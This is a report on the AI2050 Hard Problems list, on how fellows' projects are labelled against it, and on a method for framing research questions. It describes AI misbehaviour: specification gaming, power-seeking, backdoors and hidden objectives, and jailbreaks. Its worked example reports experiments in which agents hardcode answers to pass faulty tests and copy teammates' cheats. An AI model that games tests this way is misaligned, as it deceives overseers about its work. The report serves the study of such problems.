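# The AI2050 Hard Problems list as a guide for choosing AI research problems

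## What the list says and how it has changed

AI2050 is a philanthropic programme that funds research on making artificial intelligence (AI) beneficial to society by the middle of the century. Schmidt Futures, a philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, launched it in February 2022 and announced that the couple had committed $125 million over five years. The programme now belongs to Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropy that the Schmidts founded. Its co-chairs are Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google, and James Manyika. Manyika is a senior vice president at Google and its parent Alphabet, in charge of research, technology and society, according to his profile on the AI2050 site.

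AI2050 starts from a thought experiment that it calls its motivating question. Suppose it is 2050 and AI has proved "hugely beneficial to society". Which problems did people solve, and which opportunities did they take, to get there? Manyika answers in *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* with ten numbered entries in four groups, and AI2050 gives its awards for work on one or more of them.

Manyika got the question from a thought experiment that the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell put to a conference panel he was hosting. In *Getting AI Right*, Manyika (2022) says he has forgotten Russell's exact words and gives the version he now uses. The essay also raises the option of stopping AI development altogether, which Manyika calls hardly realistic given the money and strategic advantage at stake, the competition between companies and countries, and how useful people already find AI.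 His list rests on the same premise. Its entries are conditions for AI to turn out well, and they don't include the question of whether to build more powerful AI at all.

Manyika compiled the list from earlier research, from projects that he and Schmidt had taken part in, and from conversations with people who build AI or study its effects. The two men, who framed the problems, also decide who gets money to work on them, as City A.M. reported in *Former Google boss launches $125m philanthropic fund to tackle AI issues*. Manyika acts in a personal capacity, but he is an executive at a company that builds AI systems.

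### The ten problems

The first group, Capabilities, is about making AI more capable and more general while keeping it useful, safe and worthy of public trust. Problem 1 covers the scientific and technical limits on more powerful AI. Manyika's examples include causal reasoning, coming up with new scientific theories, and breakthroughs in how AI uses resources. It also covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people can. In the 2022 essay, Manyika contrasts AGI with "narrow" AI, which developers build for a specific task such as playing chess. He adds that some conceptions of AGI include the ability to improve itself and set its own goals.

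Problem 2 covers shortcomings of AI systems that may cause harm or reduce public trust in them, especially in safety-critical uses. These include biased or toxic output, factual errors, unreliability, leaks of private data, and decisions that nobody can explain. Manyika's essay distinguishes what AI does badly from what it cannot yet do, which helps to separate Problem 2 from Problem 1. For example, a face-recognition system that makes more mistakes on some groups of people than on others falls under Problem 2, while a system that cannot apply what it has learned to an unfamiliar domain falls under Problem 1, which covers limits on capability.

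Problem 3 is about keeping AI under control, and compatible with people, as it becomes more powerful and eventually reaches AGI. The central idea is alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour match what the people responsible for it intend. Some of Manyika's examples are ways alignment can fail: developers may specify the wrong goal, a system's goal may drift or become corrupted, or a system may rewrite itself into something its developers never tested. Other examples are remedies, such as "provably beneficial" systems, whose designers could prove that the systems serve human interests.

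Two more of his examples are "normativity" and "plasticity", which the 2022 essay largely explains. Normativity concerns which preferences or values a system ought to follow. Manyika cites the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who argues that building AI to match human preferences does not settle what those preferences should be. Plasticity means that people's preferences change, which makes them harder to match, and a persuasive AI system could presumably cause some of that change.

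Problems 2 and 3 are usually distinguished by competence. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, a literature review built around the list, assign harm from incompetent systems to Problem 2 and the alignment of competent ones to Problem 3. Greater capability tends to reduce the first kind of problem and worsen the second. For example, a diagnostic program that misses tumours in patients unlike those in its training data falls under Problem 2, and a better program would miss fewer. A capable AI agent given the job of improving a hospital's survival figures might find that the surest way is to turn the sickest patients away. This falls under Problem 3 because the agent is good at the job as someone wrote it down, and a more capable agent would find subtler ways to do the same thing.

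That distinction is useful for sorting projects, but it does not exactly reproduce Manyika's sorting. For instance, he puts misinformation under Problem 2, although a more capable model can write more convincing misinformation. His entries also follow a second distinction, between trouble that AI systems already cause and trouble that people expect from stronger ones. The two distinctions usually agree, but where they don't, a project could reasonably be listed under either problem.

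The second group, Impact, is about putting AI to good use and spreading the gains. Problem 4 is to make game-changing contributions with AI to one or more of humanity's greatest challenges, including those in health, climate and mathematics. Problem 5 covers the economic consequences of AI, including the future of work, ownership of creative content, and competition between firms. Manyika wants particular attention here for countries and people not leading in AI. Problem 6 is about who gets to help develop AI and benefit from it. Examples include access to resources for AI research and a wider mix of disciplines among researchers.

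The third group concerns responsibility. Problem 7 covers how people carry out AI research and fit the results into different societies, including decisions about what to publish, how to release open-source models responsibly, and how to test a system in the field where people will use it. Problem 8 covers issues at the level of companies and states, including the governance of autonomous weapons, races in which competitors cut corners on safety, treaties whose signatories can check on one another, and the stable governance of AGI as it emerges.

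The last group, Co-evolve, is about society adapting to AI. Problem 9 covers the institutions that have to keep pace: education, civic bodies, and policymakers who need to understand the technology. Problem 10 is what it means to be human in the age of AI. Manyika borrows its wording from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted that people freed from economic need would face their "permanent problem" of how to live well. Examples under Problem 10 are a world without economic striving and the search for meaning and purpose in it.

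Manyika aims for "relatively distinct" categories, but some overlap, so a problem's number narrows down a project's subject without fully specifying it. Systems of many interacting agents are an example under both Problem 1 and Problem 3. Security is an example under Problem 2, and the cyber-security of AI systems is one under Problem 8. Problem 8 also includes the governance of the most capable models, though most of the institutions that would govern them come under Problem 9.

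### What counts as solving a problem

Few of these entries have an obvious end point, and Manyika defines "solve" loosely enough to allow for that. The word can mean solving a problem outright, making dramatic advances on it, or making enough progress to "stay significantly ahead" of it as AI and the ways people use and misuse it change.

Staying ahead is the unusual part of the definition, because it compares how well people can handle a problem with how big the problem has become, and both change. If researchers build a filter that catches nearly all the fake news stories this year's models can write, then by Manyika's definition they have solved that piece of Problem 2 for now. If next year's models write differently and the filter starts to miss their stories, the piece is unsolved again, even though the researchers know everything they knew before. On this reading, Problem 2 can never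 be finished. Someone judging a project against the entry should ask how long its result will hold up as models change, and how much work it would take to renew.

The definition suits some entries better than others. Problem 4 comes closest to having a clear point at which it would be solved, since a contribution to "one or more" great challenges is enough, and a cure for a major disease would still count ten years later. Problem 10 barely fits, because it is hard to say what it would mean to be ahead of the question of how to live.

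Staying ahead most of the time would not be good enough for Problem 3, because Manyika's examples include catastrophic risks, and after a catastrophe there may be no chance to catch up. For most of the list, a temporary lapse is tolerable. If a filter fails, for example, people notice and someone builds a better one. The word "significantly" presumably stands for a safety margin, but Manyika doesn't say how large it should be or how to measure it. There is also no baseline for "dramatic". Two well-informed people could therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a problem on the list is solved, and the definition would not settle it.

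### The revision of June 2023

Manyika describes the list as neither comprehensive nor final, and plans to revise its categories and add new ones. Schmidt Futures promised frequent updates at the launch, but only one dated revision has turned up in the four and a half years since. On 31 August 2026 the page still carried the line "Working List Last Updated June 2023".

The changes to the list are hard to trace because no full copy of the 2022 version has turned up. The launch release linked to that version without reprinting it, and the programme's old web address at Schmidt Futures now shows only a short description of AI2050 as a Schmidt Sciences initiative. A partial copy survives on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI safety. The post, *Eric Schmidt's New AI2050 Fund*, reproduces the preamble and four entries that interested the poster: Problems 2, 3, 5 and 8.

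The main sentence changed in only one of those four entries, Problem 2, where high "risk" became high "potential for societal harm". The examples changed a good deal more.

| Entry | Examples in 2022 but not in 2023 | Examples new in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 2 | Goal misspecification | Factual accuracy; misinformation and other information hazards; reliability; security; privacy and data integrity; social and psychological harms |
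| Problem 3 | Race conditions | Tool use and connections to physical systems; multi-agent systems; goal misspecification, drift and corruption; self-improving and self-rewriting systems; "gain of function" risks; alignment; plasticity |
| Problem 5 | None | Intellectual property and content creation; responsible business models |
| Problem 8 | Mechanisms for safety and control | Governance of the most capable systems; governance of misuse by different types of actors |

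The original list already included AGI (in Problems 3 and 8) and verifiable treaties. It did not include self-improving systems, although Manyika had mentioned self-improvement when explaining AGI in his 2022 essay. He gives no reasons for the changes. Several of the additions (factual accuracy, misinformation, content creation, tool use) look like a response to the chatbots that had reached the public since late 2022, but that is an inference from the dates.

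Manyika's most telling change was to move goal misspecification from Problem 2 to Problem 3. In 2022 he treated a badly specified goal as one of the shortcomings of AI systems, alongside bias and toxic output. By June 2023 he had grouped it with the control of increasingly powerful systems. A researcher who cited Problem 2 for work on this subject in 2022 would now have to cite Problem 3. Two deletions also seem meant to reduce the overlap between Problems 3 and 8. Race conditions had been an example in both and now appear only in Problem 8, while "mechanisms for safety and control" was removed from Problem 8. Together, the changes give Problem 3 more of the technical work on control and leave Problem 8 with the conduct of companies and states.

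There is only indirect evidence for the other six entries. The review by Leech and colleagues came out in 2024 but covers literature up to January 2023, and its heading for Problem 2 keeps the older phrase about high risk, so they probably worked from the first version of the list. The review has ten headings, which suggests that the first version probably had ten entries. Its heading for Problem 1 does not mention AGI, which the current entry does. Manyika may have added AGI in June 2023, but the heading is weak evidence of this because the review paraphrases the list. For example, its heading for Problem 8 leaves out "companies", which appears in both the 2022 and the 2023 text.

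The LessWrong copy shows that Problems 2, 3, 5 and 8 already had their present numbers and subjects at the launch, so the first list cannot have been four broad problems that Manyika later split into ten. AI2050's *Community Perspective*, a 2023 interview with Russell, one of the programme's fellows, could suggest otherwise. It describes his project as addressing "Hard Problem 1", which it explains as "develop more capable and more general AI, that is safe and earns public trust". With "useful" added, those words now head the whole Capabilities group.

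More likely, someone at the programme numbered a group heading. The groups were already in use in 2022. Manyika's essay that year sorts the challenges into four sets that match them closely, and in November Schmidt Futures (2022) summed up the hard problems as technical capabilities, responsible deployment and benefit to society. "Hard Problem 1" in the programme's early material can therefore mean any of Problems 1 to 3. Russell's project, which aims at provably safe AI, would fit Problem 3 at least as well as Problem 1.

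Manyika has since condensed the list from ten problems to five, according to the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger. The shorter list appears in his 2024 essay for *The Digitalist Papers*, a collection on the future of AI, and not on AI2050's page. Four of the five problems correspond to the four groups. The fifth is alignment, which Manyika took out of Capabilities and made a separate problem.

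He also gave each of the five some markers of progress, which the original list lacks. One is that AI that assists workers has had a bigger effect than AI that displaces them, which economists could at least try to measure. Under alignment, he asks for reliable technical methods of matching AI systems to individual or collective preferences, and for protocols, agreed in advance, for the arrival of superintelligent capabilities. Those markers show what Manyika would accept as progress on Problem 3 more clearly than the entry itself does. AI2050's page still has the ten entries of June 2023.

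## How the programme and its fellows tie projects to the list

AI2050 chooses its fellows by closed nomination, so there is no public application form showing how a proposal should refer to the list. No university guidance for nominees has been found either.

The fullest public account of the review is a job advertisement, Schmidt Sciences' *Associate, AI2050*. The associate manages the selection, helps assess candidates and their proposals, and coordinates expert reviews. Applicants need expertise in at least one of the hard problems, so Schmidt Sciences evidently expects its staff to know the list. The advertisement doesn't specify how much a proposal's fit with the list counts, or whether nominees have to name a problem.

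The AI2050 site has a profile of each fellow, titled with the fellow's name, that includes a short project statement and a field headed "Hard Problem" (the problem label). Some fellows have also given interviews. Unsuccessful proposals stay private, so outsiders cannot tell whether AI2050 ever turned down a good project because it did not fit any entry on the list.

### Cohorts and awards

Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists 99 fellows from 2022 to 2025, and another 28 joined in 2026. Senior Fellows are established researchers, while Early Career Fellows are postdoctoral or pre-tenure. The programme usually reserves five Senior and 15 Early Career places a year, but it has appointed more than 15 Early Career Fellows in every year after the first.

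Schmidt Futures offered the first Early Career Fellows up to $300,000 each over two years, and Schmidt Sciences (2024) offered the next cohort the same terms. Senior awards are larger, and Schmidt Futures set aside up to $7 million for the seven Senior Fellows of 2023. Later announcements combine both kinds of award in one total. The totals below come from Schmidt Sciences (2024) for the 2024 cohort, the Kempner Institute's *Schmidt Sciences Awards Early Career Fellowships to Michael Albergo, Melanie Weber* (2025) for 2025, and Kohlhaas's *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (2026) for 2026.

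| Cohort | Senior | Early Career | Money announced | Length of award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | 15 | Up to $4 million (Early Career only) | Two years (Early Career) |
| 2023 | 7 | 19 | Up to $7 million (Senior) and $5.5 million (Early Career) | Two years (Early Career) |
| 2024 | 5 | 20 | Up to $12 million | Two years |
| 2025 | 7 | 21 | More than $18 million | Three years |
| 2026 | 6 | 22 | Up to $16 million | Three years |

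The philosopher David Danks, a 2026 Senior Fellow, received $1 million over three years, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship*. If the other five Senior Fellows received the same, up to $10 million remains for the 22 Early Career Fellows, or about $455,000 each. Fellows can also get extra money for computing and for projects with other fellows.

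### Four projects and their labels

Stuart Russell, whose thought experiment gave AI2050 its motivating question, was one of the first five Senior Fellows. He directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, whose *Schmidt Futures Launches AI2050 to Protect Our Human Future* (2022) describes his subject as probabilistic programming, with the goal of making AI more interpretable, provably safe and better at its tasks. A probabilistic program is an explicit model of how some part of the world works, including its uncertainties. Given some observations, a computer can use the model to infer their most likely causes.

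In Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell*, Russell argues that general-purpose AI has to know things and reason with that knowledge. His example is LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves. An AI system would need to know physics to invent LIGO, because there were no earlier LIGOs to learn from. A deep learning system stores its knowledge as a mass of numbers that people cannot easily read. Russell wants the knowledge to be explicit so that people can inspect it and use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets a specification.

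His label, "Capabilities", makes sense if the project is mainly a new way to build general AI, because Problem 1 covers limits like the lack of reliable reasoning. But Russell told AI2050 that he also wants people to have "absolute confidence" that AI will keep acting in their interests, which is the subject of Problem 3. Formal verification would only partly justify that confidence. It can prove that a system meets its specification, but someone still has to write a specification that captures what people want.

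The five papers on Russell's profile also cover a wider range of topics than his project statement, so his label describes his proposal better than his later publications. Only one paper has probabilistic programs in its title. Another is about whether a chess-playing neural network looks ahead, which is research on deep learning, the approach he hopes to replace.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, became an Early Career Fellow in 2023. Schmidt Sciences' *Dan Hendrycks* gives his label as "Alignment", and the introduction to his interview with AI2050 ties the project to Problem 3. He works on representation engineering, which involves finding the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty or harmfulness and using them to control the model.

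Hendrycks's example is jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. Developers usually respond by training the model to withstand many known jailbreaks. If they could find the internal pattern that goes with harmful content, they could instead install a "circuit breaker" that stops the model whenever the pattern appears, whatever the trick. The method depends on the pattern being a reliable sign of harm, because the circuit breaker will not stop the model if an attacker can get harmful output without the pattern.

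The project is linked to Problem 3 through control, and its statement gives the example of making a deceptive AI more truthful. But jailbreaking is mostly about misuse. A model that helps someone make a weapon may be doing what its user wants, and Manyika puts security and misapplication under Problem 2. The same tool could serve both problems. For Problem 2, an evaluator would have to test whether outsiders can get past the safeguard, and for Problem 3, whether the tool can detect or correct a model that is trying to deceive.

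Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an Early Career Fellow from 2022 who works at MIT, has the most explicit link to the list. His project statement, in Schmidt Sciences' *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, calls the work particularly important to "Hard Problem 3 (Alignment)". He wants to build AI systems that are uncertain about their rewards, the scores for how good an outcome is. Such a system assigns a probability to each of a range of possible reward functions. The "support" of that distribution is the set of reward functions with a probability above zero.

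The support matters because of how a system learns from evidence. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability of a reward function r is proportional to its earlier probability times how well it explains the evidence:

P(r | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | r) × P(r)

If P(r) starts at zero, no evidence can raise it. Suppose a household robot considers only two possible goals, a tidy house and a quickly tidied house, when its owner also wants to keep some old letters. Watching the owner will never teach it about the letters, and it may become very confident in one of the wrong goals. This matters little if the robot can only sweep the floor, but much more if it can empty drawers. Hadfield-Menell proposes to adapt the support as the system's ability to affect the world changes, which presumably means that a more powerful system should consider more possibilities about what people want.

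The statement links this work to Problem 3 because the work raises normative questions, such as what happens when an AI system's judgement changes over time, as people's ideas of good and evil do. It does not base the link on goal misspecification, although the work sounds like a remedy for it. The list's history may explain this choice. In 2022, Manyika had not yet moved goal misspecification to Problem 3, so the normative questions gave a fellow better grounds for citing Problem 3 than the technical work did.

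Juan Carlos Perdomo of New York University joined in 2026 with the label "Responsibility". Schmidt Sciences' *Juan Carlos Perdomo* describes a project on how public institutions use AI to allocate scarce resources, such as medical screening, tutoring and job training. He wants to develop a theory of how to do this efficiently and fairly, then apply it with government agencies. Good predictions alone would not be enough. For example, the people an employment office identifies with AI as most likely to stay out of work might not be the ones a training course would help most.

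Perdomo does not refer to any entry on the list in his statement. Fairness is an example under Problem 2, so the theory could have gone there. The work with agencies is a better reason for his label, since field testing comes under Problem 7.

### Safety projects from 2025 and 2026

Several recent safety projects would fit more than one entry. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, leads one on finding hidden objectives in AI models. His team will first build models with concealed harmful behaviour and then develop tools to find and remove it, according to FAR.AI's *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2025). Because the researchers will know what they hid in each model, they can measure how often a tool succeeds.

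Gleave is concerned about both backdoors and harmful objectives that a model acquires by accident in training. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted by an attacker, so it is a security matter and belongs under Problem 2. Accidental objectives belong under Problem 3. The planned tests are closer to the backdoor case because the team plants the objectives that the tool must find. The tool might still miss an objective that arose by accident, so good results would be stronger evidence of progress on Problem 2 than on Problem 3. FAR.AI refers readers to the list without saying which of the two problems the project addresses.

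Francis Bach, a 2026 Senior Fellow at the French research institute Inria, wants to audit AI systems from the outside. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, describes an auditing layer that compares a system's observed behaviour, and its results in controlled tests, with explicit safety constraints. The layer would determine whether the evidence supports an action or the system should first get more information or defer. This would address Problem 2 when a system is simply overconfident. It would also help with Problem 3 if the system behaves the same way in the tests as it does elsewhere.

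An audit that relies on testing can easily miss rare failures. Roger Grosse, a 2024 Senior Fellow at the University of Toronto, is looking for ways to put an upper limit on the probability of bad behaviour that may never appear in testing, according to Schmidt Sciences. He needs something better than more tests because, after n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still about 3/n. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses would therefore take about three million tests without a failure. Even a model that failed only once in a million uses would fail about 100 times a day if people used it 100 million times a day.

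Sahar Abdelnabi, an Early Career Fellow at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, studies AI agents that trust each other too much when they work together. She plans several layers of defence, from the design of the system to rules on what agents may do, so that an attacker cannot easily exploit that trust. Her project could plausibly be labelled with any of the first three problems, given where the list puts multi-agent systems and security.

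Danks's project is the hardest to place under a single problem. He studies a feedback loop in which people shape AI systems around their values and the systems then change those values. The effect on people's values is a case of plasticity, which falls under Problem 3, but a project on people and AI changing each other would also suit the Co-evolve group. An engineer might conclude from Danks's question that alignment has to aim at values that change, while a philosopher might ask which changes we should welcome.

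### What the labels stand for

The labels mostly follow the ten problems. "Assurance" and "Alignment" are separate labels, although Problems 2 and 3 belong to the same group. They match the words "assuring" and "aligning", which Leech and colleagues use for those problems. Two versions of the economist David Autor's profile allow a direct check of one label. Schmidt Sciences' *David Autor* has the label "Economics", while Schmidt Sciences' *David Autor 2024 Senior Fellow* has the full sentence for Problem 5.

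The labels "Capabilities" and "Responsibility" are ambiguous because they are also names of groups. "Capabilities" probably means Problem 1, since Problems 2 and 3 have their own labels, and "Responsibility" probably means Problem 7 for a similar reason. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding is the only fellow in the sample under Problem 8, and Schmidt Sciences' *Jeffrey Ding 2023 Early Career Fellow* uses the problem's full wording as his label.

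At least one fellow's project has been labelled with a group heading. Sina Fazelpour, a philosopher and computer scientist, is developing a framework for building ethical and practical values into teams of people and AI tools. Schmidt Sciences' *Sina Fazelpour* labels this project "Assurance". Schmidt Sciences' *Sina Fazelpour 2022 Early Career Fellow*, which is probably an older version, labels it with the heading of the Capabilities group. Both give the same project statement.

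The table covers 12 of the 127 fellows. They are not a random sample, because searches for particular names and labels turned them up.

| Label | Most likely entry | Fellows in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Problem 1 | Stuart Russell, Daniela Rus, Yoon Kim |
| Assurance | Problem 2 | Percy Liang, Sina Fazelpour |
| Alignment | Problem 3 | Dan Hendrycks, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Atoosa Kasirzadeh |
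| Economics | Problem 5 | David Autor |
| Responsibility | Problem 7 | Juan Carlos Perdomo |
| Full wording of Problem 8 | Problem 8 | Jeffrey Ding |
| Meaning | Problem 10 | Linda Eggert |

The labels not discussed above come from Schmidt Sciences' profiles of Daniela Rus, Yoon Kim, Percy Liang, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Linda Eggert.

These counts cannot show which problems attract the most projects. Nobody in the sample has a label for Problem 4, but the programme's announcements describe many projects that would fit it, in areas such as drug discovery, maternal mortality, energy storage and particle physics. In the 2026 cohort, Chris Maddison is working on ways to discover medicines when data are scarce, according to the University of Toronto Department of Computer Science's *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery*. Problem 4 is probably one of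 the more popular problems. The announcements describe few projects that are clearly about Problems 6 or 9, but they leave many projects out.

A single label can also omit problems that a project addresses. AI2050 allows a project to address several entries, but each of the 12 fellows has only one label. Kim, who works on language models that need less computing power, is under "Capabilities", and Problem 1 includes breakthroughs in AI's use of resources as an example. But in his project statement he also complains that expensive models hinder access, which is the subject of Problem 6, and add to carbon emissions, which would fit under Problem 7.

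Eggert's label is useful for a different reason. It shows what manageable work on Problem 10 can look like. In her project, she examines what is at stake when people delegate decisions to AI, and whether anyone has a right to a human decision. A philosopher can make progress on these questions without settling how people should live.

### Did the list influence the choice of projects?

A label could mean that the list led a researcher to a project, or that someone at the programme looked at a finished proposal and picked the nearest entry. Fazelpour's two labels show that the programme can change a label without the project changing. In the interviews with Russell and Hendrycks, the programme links their work to a numbered problem in its introductions, but neither man mentions the list in his published answers, which also suggests that the programme added the labels afterwards.

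The list probably had little influence on the first Senior Fellows. Schmidt Futures published it in February 2022, the same month it named them, so it must have chosen them before the list was public. They may have seen a draft, but Russell's idea was much older than the list. The introduction to probabilistic programming that he recommends is an article he wrote in 2015.

Later fellows had time to read the list, but some of them give other reasons for their projects. Ding told Schmidt Sciences that he began with the puzzle of China's remarkable safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power, which doesn't fit the idea that international rivalry makes countries careless. Autor starts from a gap in economics. He argues that policymakers urge companies to build technology that augments workers, but nobody can act on this advice because "augment" has no formal meaning. Both projects fit their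 entries on the list well but could have existed without them.

The best evidence on the other side is Hadfield-Menell's statement, in which he cites Problem 3 and gives a reason. But he may have had the project first and found the reason afterwards.

The list could also affect which research gets done without changing any researcher's mind. Schmidt Sciences has said that the list will guide the programme's investments, so reviewers may use it to choose among projects that researchers already wanted to do. Many of these projects are hard to fund elsewhere, and some might never have started without the award.

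Separating these effects would take an evaluation, and none has turned up in the programme's announcements, profiles or interviews. Schmidt Sciences does intend to measure the programme's effectiveness, which the job advertisement lists among the associate's duties. A good test would compare fellows' publications before and after their awards with those of nominees who narrowly missed out. If only the fellows moved towards the problems on their labels, the award probably made a difference. Finding out whether the list itself made a difference would also require early drafts of the proposals, or at least asking the fellows when they first read the list.

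## From an entry on the list to a research question

AI2050 publishes no method for turning an entry on the list into a project. The six steps below are this report's own, based on the programme's motivating question, the layout of the list and what AI2050 says it funds.

1. Describe a good outcome in 2050 and what people had to solve to reach it.
2. Choose one problem on the list and one of the examples under it.
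3. Find out what researchers have already done.
4. Narrow the example to a question whose answer could come out either way.
5. Ask whether the work would be hard to fund elsewhere.
6. State in two sentences how an answer would advance the problem.

A researcher who starts by imagining 2050 has to name a result that somebody would want before choosing a method. The result needs to be specific enough to rule out some entries on the list. "AI is safe" is too broad because it leads to most of them, whereas "hospitals let AI agents manage drug orders overnight" leads to only a few.

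The programme doesn't require researchers to choose a single problem, but doing so lets other people check whether the project answers the entry. Manyika's examples are closer to the size of a project than his entries are, though most, such as "alignment", are still too broad to study directly.

The funding question comes from Schmidt Sciences, which describes the research AI2050 supports as "typically hard to fund but socially beneficial". The question is worth asking even if a researcher doesn't want AI2050's money, because somebody else will probably do a project that other funders are keen on.

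The two sentences at the end guard against someone attaching a label afterwards. They should also specify which AI systems the answer covers, since "solving" a problem on the list can mean staying ahead of it as AI changes. A researcher who takes a question from a published research agenda can start with the literature search, but still needs the two sentences.

### Finding out what has been done

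Leech and colleagues are the obvious starting point for a literature search because they explain what makes each problem on the list hard, pick out important work on it (mostly from 2017 to 2022) and suggest what to do next. They also checked whether the list divides AI research along natural lines, using software to group workshop talks from five AI conferences by the words in them. They concede that the result is only weak evidence, because the workshops were mostly technical and offered little evidence about the list's social problems.

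One of the Schmidts' funds helped pay for the review, so it is not an independent check on whether these are the right ten problems. It also leaves out work in languages other than English. On governance, the review quotes Jack Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI, who says that many of the smartest people in AI policy circulate their work privately. A search of published papers would miss that work.

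The discussion of Problem 3 is mainly about two ways a competent system can go wrong. It can game its specification, which means doing well on the stated goal without doing what was intended. In 2017, for example, OpenAI trained a robot to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched it through a fixed camera. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp it. A system can also develop goals that nobody gave it, such as acquiring resources, because they help with almost any task.

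Developers usually respond by rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad behaviour. Leech and colleagues object that this selects for systems that look safe to whoever is judging them. Harsher penalties could favour systems that are better at hiding what they do.

Nearly all of this is about one system at a time. Under Problem 3, interacting systems appear only in a diagram, which includes the problems that can arise between systems that are each aligned on their own. A topic that a review covers so briefly may be a good place to look for a research question, but this review covers literature only up to January 2023, so someone may have filled the gap since.

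In their review, Leech and colleagues expected many of their claims about AI's limits to be wrong within a year or two, including the claim that most systems completely lack long time horizons. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now describes AI agents that can work for longer than people. This matters for Problem 3 because Leech and colleagues say power-seeking is rare because most systems cannot plan and understand how their actions affect their power in the long term. A researcher who repeated that explanation today would be relying on a weakness that has been shrinking.

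### Why narrowing a problem helps

A literature search is of little use if nobody can solve the problem. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who studied design and planning, coined the term "wicked problems" for social problems that by their nature have no solution. People cannot agree on how to state such a problem, which mixes facts with values. They also cannot tell when it is solved or learn by trial and error. Leech and colleagues contrast a city's sewers, which engineers know how to design well, with its public transport, where every choice has good and bad consequences to weigh.

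They think Problems 1 and 4 are mostly not wicked, because researchers can test whether a new system overcomes a limitation or makes a discovery. Problems that depend on values, including Problem 3, are closer to being wicked. They recommend separating questions of fact from questions of value. They argue that realistic and precise versions of the ten problems are not wicked, so partial solutions are possible.

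This is a good argument for narrowing, but solving a precise version of a problem may leave the wicked part unsolved. For example, researchers can measure how often an AI system does what its user asks without learning whose wishes it should follow when users disagree. If every researcher narrowed Problem 3 in this way, the field could make steady progress on the factual questions while nobody worked on the others.

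### A worked example: does cheating spread between AI agents?

Suppose that in 2050 hospitals, companies and governments rely on large teams of AI agents, and people have good reason to trust the results. Someone must have found out how to stop one agent's misconduct from spreading to the rest of the team.

Multi-agent systems come under both Problem 1 and Problem 3, and fellows who study them have different labels. Michael Wooldridge, a 2024 Senior Fellow at Oxford, wants to use language models to build more powerful agents that can deal with other agents whose goals conflict with their own. Schmidt Sciences labels him "Capabilities". Christian Schroeder de Witt, who works on securing systems of agents against hard-to-detect threats, has the label "Assurance" in AI2050's *Christian Schroeder de Witt*.

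A project's topic alone therefore doesn't determine which entry it belongs to. A question about what agents can achieve together would suit Problem 1, and one about attacks by outsiders Problem 2. For Problem 3, the question should be about capable agents that depart from what people want when no attacker is involved. Cheating is a good candidate because it is a kind of specification gaming. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system earns a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

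By autumn 2026, a literature search would have found recent work on this. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, bad behaviour seems to have spread through a swarm of agents in one incident, but the agents that picked it up may already have been looking for ways to cheat. An experiment can separate these explanations by controlling what each agent sees.

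Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, ran experiments of this kind at Meta. They trained small models to fake passing results on programming tests, then gave the models' code to other AI agents as a reference. After seeing ten submissions from one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its own submissions, while GPT-5.5 cheated in fewer than 1%.

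So cheating can spread between agents, at least in some models, and a researcher who had planned to ask only whether it can would have found the question already answered. It was less clear why cheating spreads and how to stop it. One narrower question is whether rejecting a cheat stops other agents from copying it. Rejection should stop them if they copy the cheat because the system approved it, but might make little difference if they copy it because it shows them a method that works.

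*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests this question among others. Harvard Business School funded the study, which is not an AI2050 project and serves here only to illustrate the procedure.

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design, the analysis and a predicted range for each hypothesis before each experiment began. They involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Every agent got a programming problem with one faulty test. For example, the task might be to add two numbers, with a test that expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault, or it could cheat by adding a line that returns 5 whenever both inputs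 are 2. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted or rejected it.

The table gives some of the main results for gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments.

| Share of agents that cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|
| 96% with one accepted cheat in the record | 44% with none |
| 68% when a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% when the acceptance stood |
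| 70% on a new problem, in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 32% after seeing an empty record |
| 39% on a new problem when a fresh agent had only notes from an agent that saw an accepted cheat | 32% when the earlier agent saw an empty record |
| 44% with a cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents | 2% with no cheating neighbour |

The rise from 44% to 96% is better evidence than a larger difference Vaid also reports, in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and 4% cheated after seeing only honest work. In the first comparison, Vaid controlled how many cheats each agent saw. In the second, the agents worked in live teams, where a problem that led one agent to cheat may have led its teammates to cheat too.

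The 44% is high partly because of how he described the task. In the first experiment, only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In a later one, 30 of 68 lone agents (44%) cheated after reading an extra sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

Rejection helped but was far from enough. Even after an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Approval clearly matters, but agents can still learn what to do from a rejected cheat.

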